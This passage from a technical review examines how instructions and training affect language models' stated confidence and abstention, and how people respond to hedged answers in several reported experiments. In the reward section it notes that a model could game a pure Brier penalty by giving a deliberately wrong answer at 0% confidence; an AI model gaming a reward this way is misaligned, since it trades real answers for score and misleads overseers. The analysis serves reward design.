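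None of these studies tests the third premise, which is about instructions. Related experiments suggest that its strict version is false, because instructions change activations well before the model writes its answer. According to Itai and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a safety prompt moves the representation of a question towards refusal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote an unrelated sentence, a concept appeared more strongly in its activations when the prompt told it to think about the concept than when the prompt told it not to.

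Instructions can also affect representations of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares activations for a bare statement with activations for the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" and reports that the request changes the geometry of truth probes. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) comes closest to the experiment needed here. It compares activations for factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and looks for a flip that occurs only under the deceptive ones. But a flip is less surprising there than it would be under an instruction to admit ignorance, because a deceptive instruction calls for the opposite answer.

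A weaker version of the premise may still be true. Laubrock cites a finding by Waldis and colleagues that instructions change how a model expresses information more than how it encodes it. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) takes it as established that prompts alter internal representations, and examines what kind of change this is. An instruction could change the activations a good deal without changing how much information they carry about whether an answer is correct.

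How much an instruction could achieve depends on why the statement falls short. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) distinguishes three cases:

- **Miscalibrated readout:** the model's output draws on the information but applies the wrong threshold. Asking differently can fix this.
- **Misaligned readout:** the information is in the activations, but the output doesn't draw on it. Neither a new threshold nor a new way of asking should help.
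- **Absent information:** there is nothing to recover.

The nearly unrelated directions in Miao and Ungar's models suggest a misaligned readout, which would make instructions unlikely to help. But a misaligned readout can't fully explain the results for every model. The I-CALM prompt improved Llama's choice of which questions to decline, and telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge probably made its wording more informative. Either those models' output already drew on some of the information, or the instruction changed more than the readout.

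An experiment could settle the question by giving a model the same questions and the same answers with and without the instruction, and recording the activations just after each answer. The researchers would train one accuracy probe on activations without the instruction and another on activations with it, then compare them on new questions:

| Result once the instruction is present | Interpretation |
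|---|---|
| The original probe works as well as before, but stated confidence changes | The instruction mainly changed the readout |
| The original probe fails, but the new one does as well as the original did | The same information now takes a different form |
| The new probe does better than the original did | The instruction made more information about correctness available |

Comparison with a neutral instruction of similar length would show how much of any change comes from the extra text alone. Miao and Ungar had most of the data needed for this experiment, since they recorded activations under notes that urged different degrees of caution, but they don't report whether the accuracy signal stayed the same across those notes. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for an instruction to admit ignorance, though one may exist.

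A developer without access to activations can run a rougher test by placing the same instruction either before the question or after a fixed answer. An instruction placed after the answer can't change what the model has already stored about the answer. If the AUROC of stated confidence improves only when the instruction comes first, the instruction has probably changed how the model evaluates its answer. If it improves equally in both positions, a change in the readout is enough to explain the gain, although the model might also be re-evaluating the answer.

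## What training changes that an instruction does not

Suppose training gets a model to state confidence that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, when no prompt had done so. The model probably already had information about which answers were likely to be right, and the prompts failed to elicit it. But training uses graded answers, so the model may also have learned something new, such as which topics it tends to get wrong. Testing the model on unfamiliar questions and probing it before training help distinguish these explanations.

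In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, with its measured accuracy as the target. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, sorted training questions by whether the model already answered them correctly, then trained it to add that it was sure or unsure. In both cases, the model imitated targets that researchers had worked out in advance. Newer methods let the model choose its own confidence and then score the choice.

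### A reward for stating the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the goal is to improve reasoning, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

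Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

reward = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is a pure loss, and it disappears only when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

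| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

A model that reports its confidence honestly still earns p² on average, so answers more likely to be correct earn more. Otherwise, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and earns exactly zero. With the Brier penalty alone, this wrong answer would score higher than an honest answer with 60% confidence, which would average −0.24. It would also score higher if the reward for correctness were kept but a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier one, since the honest answer would then average about −0.07.

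A prompt can contain the same formula, much as the I-CALM prompt specified points, but the model does not change when it states 95% and is wrong. An instruction depends on what the model has already learned about when to sound sure.

Lowering average confidence raises the reward, as does better sorting of likely right answers from likely wrong ones, and the first often raises it more. The model from the first section gets 60 of 100 questions right. Its average reward is 0.2375 if it gives every answer 95% confidence, 0.36 if it gives every answer 60%, and 0.42 if it sorts the answers into 80% and 30% groups. Two thirds of the improvement from 0.2375 to 0.42 comes from lowering the average.

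### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
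|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| The same, with token confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The AUROC of 0.68 on the other sets is the best evidence here for a real gain in discrimination, because the model had not trained on those kinds of questions. It is higher than the AUROC of the classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict errors.

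On HotpotQA, most of RLCR's gain came from changing the overall level of confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with the correctness reward to 0.21 with RLCR, but giving every answer 63% confidence would have lowered it to 0.23. The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its token confidence separated them slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Its output therefore contained useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

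In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR had the same ECE as the classifier (0.10) but a much lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). Training first on 500 written examples of how to analyse a solution's weak points closed this gap, but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Damani and colleagues compared the reward with an instruction directly. They gave the correctness-trained model RLCR's long prompt, which includes an instruction to list specific ways its solution could be wrong before stating its confidence. ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other sets. The RLCR model had ECEs of 0.09 and 0.26 respectively, even when told to skip this analysis. The comparison favours RLCR somewhat, because that model had been trained to state confidence in the required format. Without AUROC figures for the prompted model, we also can't tell whether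 the instruction improved discrimination, but it did little to lower the model's inflated average confidence, which is an easier task.

### Later tests of calibration rewards

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeated RLCR on Qwen3-8B with five sets of mathematics problems. Compared with a correctness reward, RLCR improved both the ECE of stated confidence, from 0.372 to 0.139, and its AUROC, from 0.532 to 0.753. Average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point. On AIME 2024, a hard contest, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about two of them.

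Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy can conflict with training for calibration. If a model is overconfident but more confident when it is right, changes that raise its accuracy also tend to raise its confidence, which is already too high. Damani and colleagues had proved that the best possible model under their reward is both accurate and calibrated, but the two goals can still conflict during training. Ma and colleagues therefore score the answer and the confidence separately, and apply each score only to the tokens it concerns. On AIME 2024 this gave an accuracy of 41.6% and an AUROC of 0.914.

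Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' stated confidence clusters at the top of the scale, are more sceptical of RLCR. When they trained Qwen3-8B with it, ECE fell during training but AUROC stayed flat, and they conclude that the model only shifted its confidence among a few frequently used values. In their final results, however, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other subjects. The results may differ because AUROC was measured on a different set of questions during training.

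Their explanation of the clustering is still useful. For a model choosing among fixed confidence values, the training signal for value i is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is how often the model states that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. If the model almost never says 30%, it gets almost no signal that 30% would have been right. Wang and colleagues therefore begin with examples spread over the whole scale. The target for each response averages the model's success rate on the question with the mark for that response. On a question the model gets right 30 times out of 50, a right response gets 80% and a wrong one 30%.

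This first stage alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination. On non-mathematical questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR afterwards raised AUROC to 0.71 and lowered ECE to 0.18.

### Repeated answers and later confidence as teachers

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tests a method that takes less compute on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set a confidence target between 5% and 95%. The model was then trained to give its most common answer and state the target as its confidence. The preregistered plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right.

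The plan lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, so the model learned to give 95% confidence whatever the question.

Removing the filter raised AUROC to 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.701 from token probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. This second experiment was not in the registered plan and needs repeating. A probe of the original model had reached 0.837 on the same test questions, so the model already had the information before training.

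The rescued model used only two confidence levels in practice, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave 95% and on 22% of those it gave 5%. Average confidence almost equaled average accuracy, but confidence was 18 points too high in the first group and 17 points too low in the second. Discrimination had improved a great deal while calibration was still mediocre, the reverse of what a blanket instruction to be humble would do. The paper describes the method as compressing the agreement among ten samples into one number, but the training targets count right answers, which requires an answer key. Training on agreement alone might therefore teach the model less.

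In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, before a model answers, how likely its answer is to be correct. First, a probe learns from graded answers to predict correctness from the model's activations after it has answered. The predictor then learns to match the probe's estimates using only the activations from before the answer. Kale reports that the predictor achieves much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer, and that it works on new datasets within the same domain.

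That result concerns calibration, so a better average confidence level may explain much of it. The probes did improve discrimination. Before the model answered, the best of them beat the stated confidence of open models by 0.11 in AUROC on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. Neither predictor changes what the model writes, so users would benefit only if a developer displayed the estimate or used it to decide when to search.

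### Training a model to abstain

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train models to compare reasoning instead of rating it. Each of about 70,000 examples contains two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the model learns to reproduce a larger model's judgement of which is more trustworthy. The researchers hope the trained model will then notice flaws in its own reasoning and abstain when a question has no answer. After further training in mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher on abstention than one trained without the comparisons.

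The score is F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model caught. A more cautious model can raise it without better judgement. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the published rates are complete enough to calculate d′ and c:

| Training | Prompt | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions | Ordinary | 64.9 | 1.69 | 0.83 |
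| Example solutions | Told to abstain if needed | 68.8 | 1.71 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise comparisons | Ordinary | 66.0 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| Pairwise comparisons | Told to abstain if needed | 73.9 | 1.78 | 0.54 |

Training on the comparisons raised sensitivity by about 0.07, and the instruction raised it by about 0.03. The instruction almost entirely worked by lowering the model's threshold for abstaining, and training on the comparisons made the model respond more strongly to the instruction. Olmo skipped the final stage of reinforcement learning, so the 14-billion-parameter model may have gained more. These figures also cover only unanswerable questions, not ordinary errors.

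Training can also just make an instruction permanent. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained an uninstructed model to imitate the token probabilities of a copy told to abstain on unanswerable questions. They trained it for ten updates on a single problem, which asked for the price of a phone call but omitted the initial rate. They did not tell the model that the problem had no answer.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention | False abstention |
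|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The trained copy abstained more readily than the instructed model it had imitated, on both kinds of question. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.2 with the instruction and 2.9 after training, though the first figure depends on about two false abstentions. There is no sign that training made the model better at recognising a missing premise. Similarly, Li and Gu found that probes of the model's internal states detected missing information about as well before training as after. Without an instruction, the model had often noted in its reasoning that information was missing, then invented a number anyway. For this kind of ignorance, an instruction therefore achieves much of what training can, probably because the evidence is in the question itself.

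### How post-training shifts calibration

Before a developer gives a model any instruction, several stages of training have already affected its confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with the assistants built from them on 22,267 factual questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common.

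Some of this increase comes from prompt format, whose effect Kim and Kang measured. In a separate test, Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 as an assistant with its normal chat format, but only 108 as an assistant with the base model's plain prompt. Format therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase in Llama and about two thirds in Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the trained weights, but their figures for these two models don't support that. Still, with the format held constant, the assistants made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

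Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three kinds of training on the same Qwen3-4B assistant with the same data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, reinforcement learning rewards it for producing them, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They measured confidence using option probabilities or, for open questions, a yes-or-no version of P(True).

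| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, although ECE improved under both, which they attribute to higher accuracy. Discrimination stayed level under reinforcement learning and fell under DPO. Only supervised fine-tuning, whose data included practice at judging the model's own answers, improved both ECE and discrimination, and it also spread out the confidence scores. On trivia, raising a confidence cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers below it from 25% to 31% in the original model and from 2% to 84% in the fine-tuned one. A developer could therefore set a meaningful threshold only for the fine-tuned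 model.

The effect also depends on when one measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured how well a model's token confidence before reasoning separated the mathematics problems it would solve from those it would fail. This tests only discrimination. AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning, so the trained model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. But after reasoning, its confidence was more useful than that of any other model they tested. A vote among its most confident 10% of solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. For models trained by imitation, the same filter made the vote less accurate.

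Huang and colleagues also tried to undo the overconfidence by telling Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty on 4,422 questions. Errors with at least 95% token confidence fell from 324 to 306 (5.6%), but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers, a loss they attribute to evasive hedging. Declining to answer a random third of the questions would have removed about six times as many of these high-confidence errors. The instruction may have removed a larger share of the errors in which the model was less confident.

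## How people respond to hedged answers

A hedge helps only if it changes what someone does with the answer, whether it comes from an instruction or from training. Readers might over-trust a hedged answer because it sounds honest, discount it whether or not it is right, or use the hedge to decide which answers to check. Experiments show signs of all three. How readers respond depends heavily on which answers are hedged and whether they can consult another source.

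### What an ideal reader would do

Suppose the model from the first section, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. It then hedges 32 wrong answers and 30 right ones, and states 8 wrong answers and 30 right ones plainly. A reader who knew these rates would expect a hedged answer to be right 30 times out of 62, or 48% of the time, and an unhedged one 30 times out of 38, or 79%. In general,

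p(right | hedged) = a·r / [a·r + (1 − a)·w]

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of right answers it hedges, and w is the share of wrong answers it hedges. If r and w are equal, they cancel and leave a, so the hedge tells the reader nothing.

| Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Accuracy of hedged answers | Accuracy of unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 48% | 79% |
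| 95% | 79% | 56% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | (none) |

The second row shows the same model after an instruction lowered its criterion for hedging without changing its sensitivity (d′ is 0.84 in both rows). Its unhedged answers are more reliable than before, but only 15 of its 100 answers are unhedged. In the last row every answer is hedged, and the reader is back at 60%.

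Even a well-placed hedge matters only to some readers. In the first row, it can change an ideal reader's decision only if that reader requires between a 48% and 79% chance of being right before acting. Someone choosing a film might accept any answer, hedged or not, while someone choosing a dose of medicine should check both kinds. The hedge is most useful to a reader who can check some answers but not all. Checking the 62 hedged answers leaves 8 errors, while checking 62 answers at random would leave about 15.

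Researchers use "reliance" to mean the overall rate at which people accept a model's answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. A hedge can lower reliance without making it more appropriate, much as a model that declines questions at random gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

### Readers notice hedges

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia.

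The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence, taken from token probabilities or P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues assigned these phrases to questions regardless of the model's actual confidence. Participants' estimates fell clearly with each step down in stated certainty. Longer explanations raised the estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. A long explanation may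 therefore partly offset the effect of telling people that the model is unsure.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those of people who saw ordinary explanations. The researchers describe this as a simulation. Some improvement was bound to follow. People trust "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", so any rule that puts "I am sure" on right answers more often will raise their AUROC. The experiment shows that hedges change how much people trust answers overall. The simulation suggests that well-placed hedges would also make that trust more appropriate, but nobody in the study used a model that hedged this way.

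Better estimates don't always lead to better answers, either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The questions needed specialist knowledge, so participants who correctly doubted the model usually didn't know a better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result from 2020 by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. Showing people a system's confidence made them more willing to accept its high-confidence recommendations but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system.

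Small differences in phrasing can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the share of people who relied on an answer was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". It was only 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", which most people would consider a synonym of "I'm fairly sure it's". The published percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between the two near-synonyms could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% could not. The figures count reliance on right and wrong answers together.

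### Hedges that fall on right and wrong answers alike

In an experiment at Microsoft, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I’m Not Sure, But*) tested whether hedges change what people do when they can look things up. They analysed responses from 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and they were right on four of the eight questions.

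In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The control group saw no hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
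|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges (control) | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People in the group without AI counted as agreeing with it if they happened to reach the same answer. First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. With impersonal hedges, both measures moved in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance.

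Later summaries of this study conflict. Poelitz and colleagues write that the hedges reduced people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy, but the study itself reports that accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher with first-person hedges than in the control group. Their summary does fit a narrower comparison within the first-person group, where people were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one, which is not a significant difference.

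The figures below split the questions by whether the AI was right, which shows where the improvement came from. They are estimates from an exploratory analysis, and the share of wrong answers accepted is calculated as 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
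| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

First-person hedges changed both how much people relied on the answers and how appropriate that reliance was. People rejected more wrong answers and few additional right ones, even though the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

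This probably happened because the hedges sent people to look for the answer elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching helped because the AI was right only half the time and the web was a better source, as the accuracy of the group without AI shows. Participants in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, so the hedges may have made them warier in general. If the AI were right 95% of the time, or if people had nowhere else to look, the same random hedges would help much less and could easily do harm. Kim and colleagues caution that the AI's low accuracy and frequent, poorly calibrated hedges may have affected the results.

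### Hedges that fall on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty, which makes their experiment the most relevant to instructions to admit ignorance. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI which piece to place and where. The person cannot see the AI's board, and descriptions such as "the pink piece" often fit several pieces. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece in 36% of the moves in the study.

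For the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom read these conversations from the instructor's side. After each of the AI's messages, they judged whether it had placed the right piece and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
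|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves at the same rate. A plain description of the piece already helped a lot, since readers could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, a difference that was only just significant. The hedges led people to reject few right moves. Readers given these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board.

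Overall reliance fell and became more appropriate, but the hedges were unrealistically accurate because the researchers used the answer key to place them. An ideal reader who knew this would have rejected every hedged move, yet participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge. They had not been told how reliable the hedges were and received no feedback that would have shown them.

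For the realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model to spread its belief over the 24 available pieces, and they added a hedge whenever the distribution was too wide. On the moves in the study, the model's belief had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so an ideal reader could learn almost nothing from the hedge.

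Participants accepted 87% of the correctly placed but flagged pieces when they saw only the description, and 49% when they also saw the hedge, though this comparison covers just 13 moves. Over all the moves, the difference between acceptance of right and wrong moves was smaller with the hedge than with the description alone, but not significantly so. The hedges seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell right moves from wrong ones.

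These results differ from those for the medical questions. Hedges with little or no information helped people who could search the web but not people who had only the AI's message. Hedges that follow an instruction to admit ignorance also draw on the model's own uncertainty, which usually predicts errors on factual questions better than chance, so their effect should fall somewhere between those of the two hedged versions of the puzzle task. The second row of the table suggests an easier option. A developer could ask the model to state exactly what it did or assumed, which gives readers something to check even if the model does not detect its error.

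### Hedged and confident reasoning

Many models now show their reasoning along with their answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tone of this reasoning affects how closely people read it. They showed each of 800 people recruited online one moral scenario with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied its tone from tentative, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", to confident, with words such as "definitely" and "it is evident that".

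| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People in the study reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. The difference between hedged and neutral reasoning was well within the margin of error, so the study is better evidence against confident wording than for hedging. A developer might get most of the benefit by telling a model to avoid words like "definitely", without asking it to express doubt.

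It is also unclear how much of the change came from better judgment. Park and colleagues describe the rates as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but the numbers don't match that description. Participants reported an error in 39% of the examples with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of 58%. The average across the three tones is 46%, which is closer to the 48% obtained by including the sound reasoning, in which 15.5% of participants saw an error. The rates therefore seem to include false alarms, so some of the drop with a confident tone could be people becoming less ready to report any error, rather than worse at spotting real ones.

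Park and colleagues conclude that tone left agreement and trust largely unchanged. By that standard, hedging changed how often people said they had found a flaw, without changing total or appropriate reliance. But the study may have been too small to detect the effects of that change. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who caught it. If missing a flaw causes the higher trust, a 10-percentage-point drop in detection would raise average trust by only 0.11 points. Average trust differed by 0.14 points between the hedged and confident versions, so the results are compatible with either a small effect on trust or none.

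### When hedges become routine

An ideal reader would ignore a hedge that appears on every answer. Most experiments last less than half an hour and include few hedges, so it is harder to establish whether real readers learn to do this.

Comparing languages gives some indirect evidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and people in all but Mandarin. When the prompt asked for some expression of certainty, GPT-4o chose a weak one, such as "I think", for 59% of its answers in Japanese, while 96% of its expressions in English were moderate or strong.

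The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. French and German speakers treated weak and moderate phrases about the same in both languages.

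This is what one would expect if people discount hedges that they hear all the time. In a language where speakers routinely say "I think" about things they know, the phrase is weak evidence of doubt. But Japanese speakers also relied more on strong expressions in Japanese than in English, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with hedging. They learned these habits from other people over a lifetime, too, and not from a chatbot. (Readers differ in what they take a hedge to mean even within one language, as the ratings by speakers of seven languages showed.)

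Rathi and colleagues also calculate a risk of overreliance by multiplying two rates. For GPT-4o in Japanese, 14.85% of strongly worded answers were wrong and people relied on 78.91% of strongly worded replies, which gives a risk of 11.7%. The figure for English is 7.5%. These are estimates rather than observed errors, because the two rates come from different sets of questions. Multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones with the same wording. Participants never saw the answers, so the experiment measures total reliance and doesn't show whether hedges made that reliance more appropriate.

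*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides more direct evidence on learning, though it studied numbers rather than hedges. Each of 200 people completed 50 rounds. In each round, they saw an AI's answer about a picture with its stated confidence, guessed whether the answer was right, and found out immediately. The picture gave no useful clue, so they could succeed only by learning what the AI's numbers meant. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was well centred, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the group. In the reversed group, the AI was right more often when it expressed less confidence.

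| AI's confidence | Correct guesses, rounds 1–10 | Correct guesses, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 rounds and ended up doing as well as those with a well-centred one. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. This fits the first section's suggestion that readers can correct inflated numbers if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

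Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the reader believes it to be right with probability v, where

ln[v / (1 − v)] = b + w · ln[c / (1 − c)]

The constant b is the reader's baseline trust, and w is how strongly the reader responds to stated confidence. After each round, the reader compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both:

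b ← b + α · (g − v)

w ← w + β · (g − v) · ln[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α and β vary by person and by whether the AI was right in a given round. According to the fitted model, readers at first took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI took it to mean about 13% (b = −1.9).

The same rule predicts how readers would respond to routine hedges. If stated confidence were unrelated to correctness, w would move towards zero for a reader with equal learning rates, who would end up ignoring it. The experiment did not test this, because confidence was informative in every group. But in the group with reversed confidence, 44% of people never learned the pattern. They started out expecting higher numbers to mean better answers, and by the end their average w was 0.01, meaning they paid the numbers almost no attention.

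Ordinary users have a harder task than the participants in this experiment. The AI's confidence here was so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, and language models' confidence on factual questions is far less informative. Users also seldom learn right away, or at all, whether an answer was correct. Without that feedback, they can notice that a model hedges constantly but can't tell whether to take its hedges seriously. When people do see outcomes, these may influence them more than the model's stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers.

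### Hedges in real conversations

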